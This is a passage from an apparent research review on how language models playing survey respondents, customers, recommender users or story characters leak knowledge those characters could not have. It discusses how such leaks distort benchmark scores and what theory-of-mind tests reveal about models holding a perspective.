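Lee and colleagues got round this by pairing each real item with a made-up one that had a similar name, such as "Psyllyer humb" for psyllium husk. A respondent who knows nothing about either should rate them about the same, so a consistent gap between real and made-up items suggests that the model's knowledge is affecting the ratings.

The real items were obscure supplements, skincare ingredients, food additives, household chemicals, brands and civic organisations. Reference sources recorded something clearly good about 88 of them and clearly bad about the other 90. The researchers made the twins with a nonsense-word generator and a language model from outside the families they were testing. They discarded 697 of the 1,158 candidates because at least one tested model claimed to recognise the name.

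Five commercial models, three versions of GPT-5.6 and two of Gemini 3.5 Flash, then gave 145,560 ratings on seven-point scales. Most of the respondents they played were unlikely to know the subject, given their occupation, education and interests. In one part of the experiment, the prompt also stated that the respondent had never heard of the item. In the other two parts, the researchers asked the respondent whether they had heard of it, either before or after the rating.

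In a separate check with 24 real items, two of the models were given the sentence in the prompt and answered 96 questions each about whether the respondent knew the item. Neither ever said yes. But with the same sentence in the prompt, the models rated favourable real items 0.324 points higher than their twins (95 per cent interval 0.243 to 0.407). The gap was positive for every model, from 0.188 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.407 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 72 of the 88 items scored above their twins.

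The sentence probably helped a little. Without it, respondents claimed to recognise 14.3 per cent of the favourable real items, as a person who knew little about the subject might. Even after the researchers left those cases out, the gap was 0.391 when the familiarity question came before the rating and 0.467 when it came after.

These effects are small compared with the gap of at least 2.8 points between favourable and unfavourable items when the models played experts who could use their knowledge. So the models suppressed most of the effect of their knowledge when they played low-knowledge respondents. But a difference of a third of a point could easily change the result of a survey that compares two similar products.

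### Why a pooled average hides the effect

For items with a bad record, the average gap between real items and twins was only +0.077, with an interval from −0.057 to +0.204. That looks as if the models leaked only good news. The results for each subject, again with the "never heard of it" sentence, are quite different:

| Subject | Favourable items minus twins | Unfavourable items minus twins |
|---|---|---|
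| Household chemicals | +0.285 | −0.565 |
| Food additives | +0.505 | −0.153 |
| Skincare | +0.315 | +0.162 |
| Supplements | +0.328 | +0.184 |
| Brands | +0.505 | +0.631 |
| Civic organisations | +0.052 | +0.244 |

A model's knowledge could affect a rating in two ways. It may recognise the name as belonging to something real, which could raise the rating whatever the item's record. It may also draw on the record itself, which should raise the ratings of good items and lower those of bad ones. Call the first effect F and the second S. If each has the same size for good and bad items, the two gaps are

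d_pos = F + S and d_neg = F − S,

and solving for the two effects gives

F = (d_pos + d_neg)/2 and S = (d_pos − d_neg)/2.

For household chemicals, the two gaps add up to −0.280 and differ by 0.850. F is half the sum, −0.140, and S is half the difference, +0.425, so the ratings mostly follow the chemicals' records. For brands, F is +0.568 and S is −0.063, so the ratings mostly reflect whether the company exists.

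Lee and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the questions. The question about household chemicals was how safe the substance is to use around the home, and a documented hazard is directly relevant to that. The question about brands was how likely the respondent was to buy from the company. A real company with a bad record may still seem a better choice than an invented one.

The two effects nearly cancel in the average. The gap for unfavourable items was −0.359 across household chemicals and food additives, and +0.438 across brands and civic organisations. Each pair of subjects had 32 such items, so their combined average is about +0.04. Including the remaining items, in skincare and supplements, raises the overall average to +0.077.

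The values of F and S are less certain than the reversal. F may be negative for household chemicals because a known hazard lowers a rating by more than a known benefit raises it, which is a simpler explanation than recognition of a chemical's name lowering its rating. The formula assumes that the benefit and the penalty are equal in size, so a benefit of 0.285 and a penalty of 0.565 would give F = −0.140 even if recognition had no effect. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the split depends on this assumption. They also grouped the subjects only after seeing the pooled result, and the subjects differ in their items as well as their questions, so the wording of the question may not be the cause.

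Researchers could miss leaks like these if they check a synthetic survey by comparing its overall averages with a human survey's. Lee and colleagues recommend adding made-up counterparts of real items to the questionnaire and comparing responses to the two separately for each type of question.

### Would people rate the twins the same way?

Lee and colleagues had no human respondents. A real bus driver who had never heard of psyllium husk might still prefer it to "Psyllyer humb", because "husk", unlike "humb", suggests a plant. A strict test for a leak would change only the hidden fact, but this one also changes the name that the respondent reads on the questionnaire.

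The names were imperfectly matched. Token count distinguished real items from made-up ones somewhat better than the researchers had meant to allow. When the models rated the twins without playing a persona, they also scored the twins of favourable items 0.791 points above the twins of unfavourable ones, so even the made-up names had somewhat positive or negative connotations. However, when the researchers sorted the twins into four groups by plausibility, the gap between real items and twins was at least 0.290 in every group, not just the least plausible one.

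Telling these models that a respondent had never heard of an item therefore didn't make them rate it like a made-up one. Leaked knowledge is the most likely reason, but the experiment can't distinguish it from guesses based on the name. The experiment also tested models from only two companies, and those same models had screened the twins. Showing the names to people who don't recognise them would be the most useful next step.

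### How a simulated customer works

Developers also use simulated people to test AI agents, which are models that can operate other software. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, one model plays a customer of a shop or an airline and another is the agent under test. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) describes the setup. The customer's prompt contains a script with a goal, such as returning an air purifier, and the details needed to achieve it. The agent has the company's policies, along with tools for searching and changing the company's database. At the end, a program checks whether the database matches the one correct outcome and whether the agent told the customer everything it should have.

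The simulated customer should know their own name and what they bought, but not what is in the database, which sequence of actions solves the task, or what a search has found before the agent reports it. Lee and colleagues warn that such leaks could make a simulated user unnaturally cooperative and inflate the agent's score.

Some newer tests state the restriction explicitly. In *CARE* (2026), which concerns customer-service agents, the simulated user sees only the messages and pages that a real user would see. This is meant to stop the user from revealing a result before the agent has produced it, since the agent could then simply repeat the expected answer. The simulator in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) may use only facts from a list or from the conversation so far.

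A model playing the customer can still leak knowledge even when the database is kept out of its prompt. Its training data may have included the benchmark's tasks and solutions. It also has far more knowledge than most customers of how returns and bookings work, so it may phrase a request exactly as the agent needs it.

### How simulated customers differ from people

Seshadri and colleagues first kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. Across 115 retail tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0 per cent of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8 with GPT-4o, 71.3 with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer could thus raise an agent's score by almost 9 points by changing only the simulated customer. The researchers could not tell whether Sonnet 4.5 was a more capable customer or had seen the tasks in training.

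They then had people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in 18 of the tasks. They chose these by running each task five times with simulated customers and taking three tasks at each level of success, from zero successful runs to five. The agent's average success rate with simulated customers was therefore 50 per cent. With Americans it was 45.2 per cent, but the gaps were larger at some levels. With Americans, the agent succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time on tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, and 39.0 per cent of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five runs.

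Part of the first gap may come from how the researchers chose the tasks. An agent can fail a task five times in a row partly through bad luck, and that task would look easier in a second round even with the same simulator. Fresh simulated runs of the 18 tasks would have shown how large this effect is.

Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, matched for difficulty. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9 per cent of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5 per cent of those with people. They blamed the customer alone for 40.0 and 62.2 per cent, respectively. People misunderstood things or followed only part of their instructions. Testing an agent without such customers gives it no practice at recovering from their mistakes.

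*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators as users on all 165 τ-bench tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout. The agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulators. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models used as simulators than with people.

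In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person playing the customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". He gave other details only when asked, and the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the name and postcode in full sentences, immediately added that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. Across all tasks, 29.0 per cent of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0 per cent of GPT-4o's.

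Simulated customers also complained less when something went wrong. In an airline task, the agent brought up the wrong booking, and the person replied "Wrong reservation" and then repeated it. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, apologised, said it wasn't sure which booking was the right one, and asked the agent to add three bags to a booking the agent had just said was for a different trip. GPT-4o changed its approach or request in 19.1 per cent of its messages, compared with 8.4 per cent for people. The researchers counted such reactions by searching all messages for set words and phrases, so these figures don't measure how often a reaction followed a mistake by the agent.

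Zhou, Sun and colleagues conclude that simulators create an "easy mode" for agents. But the agent did worse with each of the four models specially trained to simulate people than it did with real people. One of these models, UserLM-8B, supplied almost twice as many names, numbers and other identifiers per message as people did, so volunteering a lot of information evidently doesn't guarantee that an agent will succeed. The researchers attribute the lower success to these models' difficulty in following complicated scripts.

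### Is leaked knowledge the cause?

Both studies show that simulated customers behave differently from people, but not that this happens because the model uses knowledge the customer could not have.

The air purifier task shows the difference. GPT-4o's Daiki Johnson gave his name and postcode, which the customer would know, and did not know his order number. He told the agent what he knew more quickly and clearly than the person did, but the conversation contains no obvious leak. A bounded perspective limits what a character can draw on, so a customer can be talkative without going beyond it.

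The differences may also have other causes. Companies train chat models to be polite and helpful, and the models may stay somewhat polite and helpful when they play a customer. A model also rereads its whole script before every message, while a person may skim it or forget a detail. The people in these studies were playing a part too, and someone who is really waiting for a refund may be angrier than any of them.

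A researcher could isolate leaks by writing two versions of a task with the same script but different databases, one listing the replacement lamp as in stock and the other as discontinued. The customer should behave the same way in both until the agent reports the stock. If the database isn't in the customer's prompt, it will do so unless the model has memorised the benchmark. The researcher could test for memorisation by altering the published database and checking whether the customer still acts on the original.

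*Not Every User Says It All* (2026) takes the opposite approach and varies how much the customer conveys without changing what the customer knows. The paper points out that prompting a simulator to be vaguer also changes what it knows and wants. It instead lets the simulator speak normally, then randomly replaces each sentence with "[inaudible]", with a probability of up to 40 per cent, before the agent receives the message. Any drop in the agent's performance is therefore due to the missing words.

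### Customers who answer before anyone asks

A simulated customer can distort a test by giving information too early, even if the customer is entitled to have it. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) measured how well seven simulators followed their instructions on 375 customer-service tasks, with GPT-5.5 as the agent. Each simulator had a private description of what the user knows, doesn't know and wants, and was instructed to give specific information only after the agent asked for it.

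The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 write four to eight checks for each task and judge the conversations against them. A conversation passed only if the simulated user met every check that applied. In 24.4 per cent of the conversations where the agent succeeded, the simulated user failed at least one check.

The most common fault was premature disclosure, with 480 cases. In one telecoms task, the customer opened with "I'm John Smith, by the way," and gave his phone number before the agent had asked for either. When users disclosed information prematurely, the agent's success rate was only 4 percentage points lower on average, and it was higher in more than half of the comparisons. But in successful conversations with premature disclosure, the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions, so it got the same reward for doing less of the work that the task was supposed to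 test.

The overall score can therefore look normal even when the simulated user makes mistakes. On the telecoms tasks, the agent succeeded 94.7 per cent of the time whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1-mini played the customer. But GPT-4.1-mini passed all its checks in 73.7 per cent of conversations, and Sonnet in only 47.4 per cent.

Some of the other faults were also claims that the customer could not have known to be true. Gemma-26B said that a picture message had gone through, although the last check on the phone had failed and nothing since had shown that it worked. The model made this up rather than leaking it, because it wasn't drawing on a hidden fact, but an agent could still end the call because of the claim.

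Jain and Sandhu say they measure how well simulated users follow instructions, not how closely they resemble people. Many real customers, for example, give their name before anyone asks. The same model wrote and applied the checks, and one author reviewed only a small sample of them.

### Simulated users who name the film

Tests of conversational recommenders provide much more direct evidence of leaks. These systems chat with someone about what they like and then suggest something, such as a film. To test one automatically, developers pick a target film and have a model play a person who would enjoy it. That person is looking for a suggestion, so they shouldn't be able to name the target.

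iEvaLM, an early simulator of this kind, included the target film's title in the simulated user's prompt. Zhu, Huang and Sang (2024), in *How Reliable is Your Simulator?*, found that the simulated user sometimes told the recommender the title. They recalculated the scores without the successes that followed such a leak. They also built a simulator, SimpleUserSim, that was given only the film's attributes, such as genre, until the recommender had found the film.

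The table gives the percentage of conversations in which the recommender's top suggestion was the target. The conversations are based on a collection called ReDial. The first three systems are specialised recommenders, and ChatGPT here means GPT-3.5.

| Recommender | User knows the title | The same, without leaked successes | User knows only attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBRD | 3.3 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
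| BARCOR | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| UniCRS | 21.9 | 8.1 | 7.3 |
| ChatGPT | 22.0 | 14.9 | 20.9 |

UniCRS and ChatGPT look equally good when the simulated user leaks the film's title. When the simulator isn't given the title, ChatGPT finds the film almost three times as often as UniCRS. A leak can therefore change which system seems best as well as raise scores. UniCRS apparently gained far more than the other systems from the leaked titles.

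The middle column probably understates how good ChatGPT was. It keeps the failures but leaves out every success that followed a leak, including those the recommender would have achieved anyway. Withholding the title is a better comparison, although SimpleUserSim also used different prompts for small talk, questions and suggestions, which may have affected the results. The effect was also smaller on a second dataset, where withholding the title lowered UniCRS only from 28.0 to 25.6 per cent and left ChatGPT's score almost unchanged.

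Many of the original conversations contained the title too, because the people who had written them mentioned it. Changing the simulator can't fix that.

SimpleUserSim sometimes revealed the target title even when its prompt did not include it. For instance, when the simulated user named a favourite director, the model might list that director's best films, and the target could be among them. These leaks came from the model's parametric knowledge, but they were too rare to affect the scores much.

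Some developers still put the answer in the simulator's prompt. *Thought-Augmented Planning for LLM-Powered Interactive Recommender Agent* (2025) describes a simulator that receives the target item along with the user's query and profile. A careful prompt may keep the model from naming the item, but the item can affect how the simulated user describes what they want.

*Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (Nair, Wu and Wang, 2026) uses the term "data leakage" differently, for a simulator copying film titles from the customer history it was given. The researchers gave a simulator a list of films that a real Amazon customer had reviewed. Of 100 replies that mentioned films from the list, almost all repeated the titles word for word. The researchers then replaced the list with a short summary of the customer's taste, such as a liking for "character-driven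 crime dramas with moral ambiguity", and found no copied titles in 100 samples. The simulator's choice of films also became more varied, with entropy rising from 6.42 to 9.27, compared with 10.07 for real customers.

A customer knows which films they have seen, so naming those films isn't a leak by the definition used here. The summary makes the simulator less repetitive, but it could also cause over-suppression. A simulated user who has only the summary can't say they loved *Goodfellas*, which a real person might tell a recommender.

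### One writer or two

A simulator can also leak because one model writes both sides of a conversation. In *Is this the real life?* (Zhou et al., 2024), a single model writing both characters made them mention their mutual friend suspiciously early. Zhou and colleagues compared this arrangement with separate agents that had private information, using GPT-4 to score how well the characters achieved their goals in 450 conversations for each model and arrangement. Both GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B scored significantly higher as a single writer.

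That comparison changes two things at once, since a single writer knows both characters' secrets and controls what they both do. The researchers therefore added a condition in which separate agents could read each other's goals and secrets. When the task was to find a mutual friend, these "mind readers" did about as well as the single writer, and both did much better than ordinary agents. The single writer's advantage on this task evidently came from access to the information rather than control of both characters.

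When haggling over a price, the mind readers did significantly worse than the single writer. Single-writer conversations ended in a sale 94 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for ordinary agents. Knowing the other side's target price doesn't explain most of this difference. A writer who controls both characters can make them agree, whereas a separate seller can refuse.

After GPT-3.5 was trained on conversations in which one model wrote both sides, it reached a deal 93 per cent of the time, even when a separate agent played each side. The researchers think it had learned to be agreeable rather than to negotiate. Developers who train an assistant on such conversations may teach it that customers always agree.

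### How a leak changes a score

A leak most obviously inflates the score, as when a simulated user names the film or describes a fault in the words of the repair manual. It can also lower the score, because a simulated user who knows the target may turn down a different film that a real person would have happily watched, and the recommender then gets no credit for a good suggestion.

The effect also depends on what the test is meant to measure. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) tests whether an assistant can work out a user's preferences over a long period, so a simulated user who states them outright removes most of the difficulty. Its simulator gives only the minimum feedback needed to complete the task. Stating preferences outright might hardly matter in a test of whether an assistant can operate a booking system.

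Restricting what the simulated user knows can also make the assistant's behavior easier to measure. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) takes fully specified tasks and removes some of the information or makes it ambiguous. The simulated user gets exactly what is missing, as question-answer pairs, and reports which pairs each of the assistant's questions covers. A program can then check whether the assistant asked for everything it needed, not only whether it finished the task.

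### What an evaluator should report

Readers of a benchmark often can't tell what the simulated user knew. Zhou and colleagues had to search through the code of one well-known simulation to find out whether a single model had written all the characters. They propose a "simulation card" that gives such details, along with the simulation's intended use and how its makers evaluated it. For a test with simulated users or respondents, it would be useful to report:

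- everything in the simulator's prompt, and in particular whether it includes the target item, the solution or another participant's private information;
- which model played the user, and whether the test was public before that model's training ended;
- how the agent's score changes with several different simulators;
- how often the user leaked, withheld something they should have said or spoke too soon, with a separate count for each fault;
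- for surveys, the gap between real items and made-up twins for each type of question.

Evaluators also need some human data. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that includes easy and hard ones from each domain. The evaluator should report whether the agents rank in the same order with people as with simulators. In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues collected people's conversations with a good recommender and a deliberately bad one. A tester can use such data to check whether a simulated user gets as dissatisfied with the bad recommender as people do.

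People's ratings can also reveal faults in the automatic score. In the τ-bench comparison, people judged that the agent had succeeded in 70.6 per cent of the conversations the program marked as failures, and that it had failed or only partially succeeded in 33 per cent of those it marked as successes. Eliminating leaks from the simulator would not fix these faults in the scoring.

Prompting a simulator to act more like a person does not reliably make it more realistic. Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and get annoyed at mistakes in 50 tasks. The share of its words that came in the first two messages fell from 43 to 38 per cent, closer to the 32 per cent for people. But it expressed uncertainty in 13 per cent of its messages, about twice as often as people did, and the success rates of the agent it was talking to moved further from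 the agent's success rates with people.

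## Theory-of-mind tests: describing a perspective and acting from it

Psychologists have long tested whether children understand that other people can be wrong. In a typical false-belief task, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The child then says where Sally will look for it. Anne has to move the marble because otherwise a child who considered only where the marble was would also answer correctly. Other versions of the task use Maxi's chocolate or Vicki's violin.

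According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Michal Kosinski reported in 2023 that models such as GPT-3.5 passed classic children's tests like this one, although nobody had trained them for the task. Passing such tests doesn't settle whether a model can play Sally, because in that role it gets no question to remind it of what she missed.

### Mary and the mouldy crisps

A model can recognise that someone is unaware of a fact and still predict that they will act on it. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, which appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, showed this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of crisps has mould in it, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the till. Each story comes with three questions:

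- Awareness: is Mary likely to know about the mould?
- Behaviour: will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
- Judgement: Mary paid for the crisps. Was that reasonable?

The right answers are that she doesn't know, that she will pay and that she acted reasonably. The stories avoid words like "sees" and "notices", so a model has to infer that nobody can see into a closed can. Other stories involve hidden flaws in second-hand goods, unseen cheating and locked phones. Four language models wrote 3,600 stories, and the researchers kept only those that three human checkers accepted in every respect.

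Gu and colleagues tested 21 models. Ten answered more than 95 per cent of the awareness questions correctly. Their scores are below, in per cent, where guessing would give 50.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4 | 96.6 | 63.0 | 19.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.3 | 64.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
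| GPT-4.5-preview | 97.0 | 67.8 | 26.7 |
| o1 | 98.6 | 58.8 | 32.5 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

Seven of the ten models scored at least 30 points lower on behaviour than on awareness. DeepSeek-R1 and o1-preview, which reason before they answer, had smaller gaps of 23.5 and 11.5 points, but o1 and GPT-5 also reason first and had gaps of 39.8 and 34.1.

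The judgement scores are more telling because many are far below the 50 per cent that guessing would give. Llama-3.1-405B was right only 10 per cent of the time, calling a sensible action unreasonable in nine stories out of ten. It apparently based its answer on the mould, although it could say that Mary didn't know about it.

The word "reasonable" is arguably ambiguous, since buying mouldy crisps is a bad idea whatever the buyer knows. Gu and colleagues tried other wordings on three models, and none of the models scored above 30 per cent. They also asked people about 50 of the stories. People's accuracy fell much less from awareness to judgement than the models' did, so most people evidently understand the question as intended.

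A bigger weakness is that every main character in *SimpleToM* is unaware, so the right answer to the awareness question is always "no". A model that always answered "no" would score 100 per cent. Llama-3.2-1B scored 91.8 per cent on awareness, far above the larger Llama-3.2-3B's 62.1, but only 22.1 per cent on behaviour. A bias towards answering "no" explains this better than understanding does. Gu and colleagues left out characters who know the fact because a model can answer correctly about them without reasoning about their mental states. But including such characters would reveal when a model always answers "no", just as Zhang's controls reveal over-suppression.

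### How far reminders help

Gu and colleagues then gave three of the models various kinds of help. Each cell gives the behaviour score, then the judgement score, in per cent:

| Help | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 / 15.3 | 58.2 / 10.0 | 67.0 / 24.9 |
| Told to think step by step | 62.8 / 39.2 | 57.2 / 35.2 | 77.2 / 39.4 |
| Shown its own answer about awareness | 82.8 / 42.2 | 89.5 / 25.8 | 96.9 / 84.1 |
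| Told to think about what each person is aware of | 87.4 / 86.7 | 87.5 / 79.9 | 92.7 / 77.8 |
| Shown its answer and told to think about awareness | 93.5 / 94.7 | 94.9 / 90.7 | 96.9 / 96.5 |

Telling a model to think step by step helped much less than telling it to consider what the character is aware of. In one story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the box. When GPT-4o was told to think step by step, it reasoned that the snake would make safety the neighbour's main concern. It predicted that he would keep his distance and call animal control, when he would more likely offer to carry the box. When told to consider the neighbour's awareness, GPT-4o noted that he didn't know about the snake.

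The reminder may work mainly by raising the subject. Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Jev-ToM* with Jev, a model that picks from a list of options instead of writing text. On 200 *SimpleToM* behaviour questions, Jev scored 65.0 per cent without help, 80.5 when the prompt included the awareness question without an answer, and 88.5 when it also included Jev's own answer. Jev made exactly the same choices when its answer was replaced with an automatic "No". The improvement therefore doesn't show that Jev used an inference about the particular person in the story.

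The newest model that Gu and colleagues tested was GPT-5, from August 2025. Chung and colleagues tested some later models on 891 *SimpleToM* questions. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 49.7 per cent and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 67.0 per cent, while Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, scored 65.3 per cent. So some models from 2026 still do badly, but neither team tested the strongest models of late 2026.

### Predicting what a character will do next

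*Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses longer stories. In one, Mark throws a stick for his dog Rufus in a park. Deep in the bushes, Rufus stops beside someone who is bleeding and barely conscious. Mark can't see this and calls the dog's name. The model has to say whether Mark will look for Rufus or call 911. The test has 500 such two-option questions. It was not given to chimpanzees; the paper's title refers to research suggesting that apes can't track what other apes know.

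GPT-4o was right 49 per cent of the time, GPT-5.4 61 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro 67 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5 69 per cent. Two people given the same instructions got 92 per cent. The researchers call most of the models' results near-random, but a score near 50 per cent doesn't show that a model chose at random. The score would be zero for a model that always acted on the hidden fact and 100 for one that never did. GPT-4o chose the action that required the hidden fact in about half the stories, and we can't tell from its score why it did so in those stories and not in the others.

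In the second task, the model read 1,000 stories of about 600 words. In half of them, a character did or said something that depended on knowledge the character couldn't have. The model had to say whether the story was consistent. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| | Consistent stories | Inconsistent stories | All stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92 | 10 | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 93 | 27 | 60 |
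| Gemini 3 Pro | 28 | 86 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88 | 48 | 68 |
| Two people | 82 | 70 | 76 |

Models with overall scores near 50 here can make opposite errors. GPT-4o accepted nearly every story, while Gemini 3 Pro found fault with most of the sound ones. A developer who used GPT-4o to check role play for leaks would probably miss most of them, and one who used Gemini 3 Pro would get many false alarms.

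The two people answered only 50 questions per task, but their lead on predicting actions is too large to be due to chance. On the second task, the margin of error is roughly ten points either way, so the difference between their 76 and Claude's 68 may be due to chance.

More reasoning made little difference. GPT-5 scored 57 per cent on the first task at low effort and 58 per cent at high effort. But telling models to pay attention to what the character knew raised accuracy on that task by an average of 14.8 percentage points, and the best model reached 85 per cent. This fits the results with the snake in the toolbox.

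The models may also have chosen the 911 call because the plot seemed to be heading there, without representing Mark as knowing anything. Stories rarely mention an injured person in the bushes for no reason, and a model trained on fiction could have learned this. The human readers presumably know this about stories too, but they rarely made the same mistake.

### Filtering the story first

A model may be distracted by events Sally didn't see. SimToM, which Wilf and colleagues published in 2024, addresses this by having the model cut those events before it answers. The shortened story ends with the marble in the basket, so the model can say where the marble is without reasoning about a false belief.

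Jeon and Lee pointed out that models may filter out the wrong events. *Perceptions to Beliefs* (Jung et al., 2024) separates inferring what a character perceives from inferring what the character then believes. A model could fail at either step. It might recognise that Sally missed the move and still expect her to look in the box, or it might wrongly assume that she saw the move and reason correctly from there. Filtering addresses perception directly, but a character can also see an event and misunderstand it, as Maisie often does.

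Later tests of SimToM have been less encouraging. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) compared several prompting methods on three small models and four benchmarks. SimToM was the best prompt in only one of the 12 combinations, where it raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 40.5 to 45.6 per cent. Putting a few related questions with their answers in the prompt raised it to 60.4 per cent.

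Models can still answer poorly when they are told exactly what the characters think. Saxena and colleagues gave models correct tables of the characters' mental states on DynToM, a benchmark about how those states change over several scenes. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose only from 35.7 to 42.2 per cent, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 19.7 to 22.0. The questions are harder than the one about whether Mary will pay, because they have seven or eight options and concern how the states relate and change, but the failures can't all come from misjudging what a character perceives or believes.

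### How a model looks up a belief

Prakash and colleagues traced how models answer questions about beliefs in simple stories. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The containers are opaque, and neither character sees what the other does. The answer is "coffee" if the question is what Carla believes is in the cup, and "unknown" if the question is what Bob believes is in it.

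The researchers found that Llama-3-70B answers by a process they call a lookback:

1. As it reads, the model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. With the activations for "coffee", it stores the markers for Carla and the cup.
2. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model uses their markers to find the matching entry and retrieves the marker for the second drink.
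3. It uses that marker to retrieve the word "coffee".

The evidence comes from copying activations between runs. The researchers used a second story with different drinks, in which the answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. They copied activations from the end of that prompt into the run on the original story. When they copied from the late layers, the model answered "tea", because it had already retrieved the word by then. When they copied from certain middle layers, it answered "beer", which is the first drink in the original story but not the answer to either question. The activations from those middle layers must therefore have carried the drink's position, but not yet the drink itself.

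If Bob can watch Carla, the model uses the marker for who sees whom to find her drink. The coffee stays in the model's input even when Bob can't see it, so the model keeps to his perspective through what it retrieves when asked about his beliefs.

A question about what Bob will do, or a cue to speak as Bob, might not start the same process as a question about what he believes. Steele and colleagues' results also suggest this, but it is only a hypothesis, because Prakash and colleagues asked only about beliefs and analysed 80 examples that the model had answered correctly. Their stories also stated who could see whom, whereas *SimpleToM* requires the model to infer this using common sense.

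### What a high score leaves open

These results support an argument that a high score on questions about what characters know does not show that a model can hold a character's perspective:

1. A model holds a character's perspective only if facts the character lacks have no effect on what the character says and does, even when nobody has raised the subject of what the character knows.
2. A question such as "Does Mary know about the mould?" raises that subject.
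3. A model can answer such questions correctly and still use the fact when nobody raises the subject.
4. Therefore, a high score on such questions does not show that the model can hold a character's perspective.

The first premise follows from the definition of a leak, and the second is hard to dispute. The third is an empirical claim, which *SimpleToM* supports for models up to GPT-5 and the gap between awareness and compliance in *CHARM* supports for some newer ones. However, most of the proprietary models in Zhang's experiments both recognised the character's limits and kept to them. The argument therefore shows only that a model with a high score can still leak often, not that a high score predicts frequent leaks.

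The behaviour questions in *SimpleToM* come closer to role play, but the model still only has to describe what Mary will do, such as pay, and doesn't have to speak as her. *DialToM* (2026), a benchmark about conversations, takes up a related distinction from Riemer and colleagues. Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict what others will do, and functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. A model may predict a partner's move correctly and then choose its own move as if it had made no prediction.

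One reply is that describing and acting are separate skills, so a model that fails to act on a belief may still understand it. Saxena and colleagues cite psychological research on people who identify others' beliefs correctly but don't use them to predict behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives an example from the game Bach or Stravinsky, in which two players prefer different concerts but would rather go together than apart. GPT-4 could say that the players should take turns but didn't do so when it played.

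The effect of reminders supports this reply. In Saxena and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B predicted behaviour correctly in 28.9 per cent of *SimpleToM* stories without a reminder and 63.2 per cent with one, so it could evidently do better than its first score. But such gains can be limited to one kind of question. When the model was given an answered example instead, its behaviour score rose to 66.0 per cent while its judgement score fell from 26.2 to 14.0 per cent. Saxena and colleagues leave open whether the model lacks the ability to avoid the remaining errors or has it and fails to use it.

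The reply is a good defence of the claim that models understand other minds. But if the butler in a detective game gives away the letter's location, the game is spoiled for the player whether or not the model understood what the butler knew. Whether it understood matters more to the developer, because a prompt may be enough to bring out an ability the model already has.

If describing a perspective and acting from it are separate skills, a model could also be better at acting. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found some signs of this. The researchers put agents in a simulated house. Each agent had private information, could enter only some rooms and could send only a few messages. To succeed, an agent might have to tell a partner that a bowl was on a table the partner couldn't see. Afterwards, the researchers asked the agents what their partners knew. On the standard tasks, Gemini-Pro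 completed 39.2 per cent of runs but passed these questions in only 27.5 per cent.

On a harder set, the order reversed. The score was 6.7 per cent for completing the task and 63.3 per cent for answering the questions. None of the seven models completed any of these tasks in all three attempts. But the researchers had generated the set largely from examples of tasks that models had failed, so low completion rates were to be expected. The two percentages are also hard to compare, because completing a task requires a long series of correct actions by several agents.

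In other experiments, models acted well on what they inferred about others. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had models and people play rock-paper-scissors against a program that reasoned about its opponent at different depths. GPT-5 adapted to each depth and did better than the people. In another game, a worker chooses whether to work or shirk, and an employer chooses whether to inspect. GPT-4.1's average payoff as the worker rose from 18.5 to 27.8 when it had to predict the employer's choice first and its move was then set to the best response to that prediction. Gemini 2.0 Flash's payoff also rose, from 14.2 to 22.4, although its predictions were worse than chance, so a better grasp of the opponent can't explain every improvement. These games also don't require a model to ignore anything it knows, as it must when it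 plays Sally.

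## What leaks show about the stability of a persona

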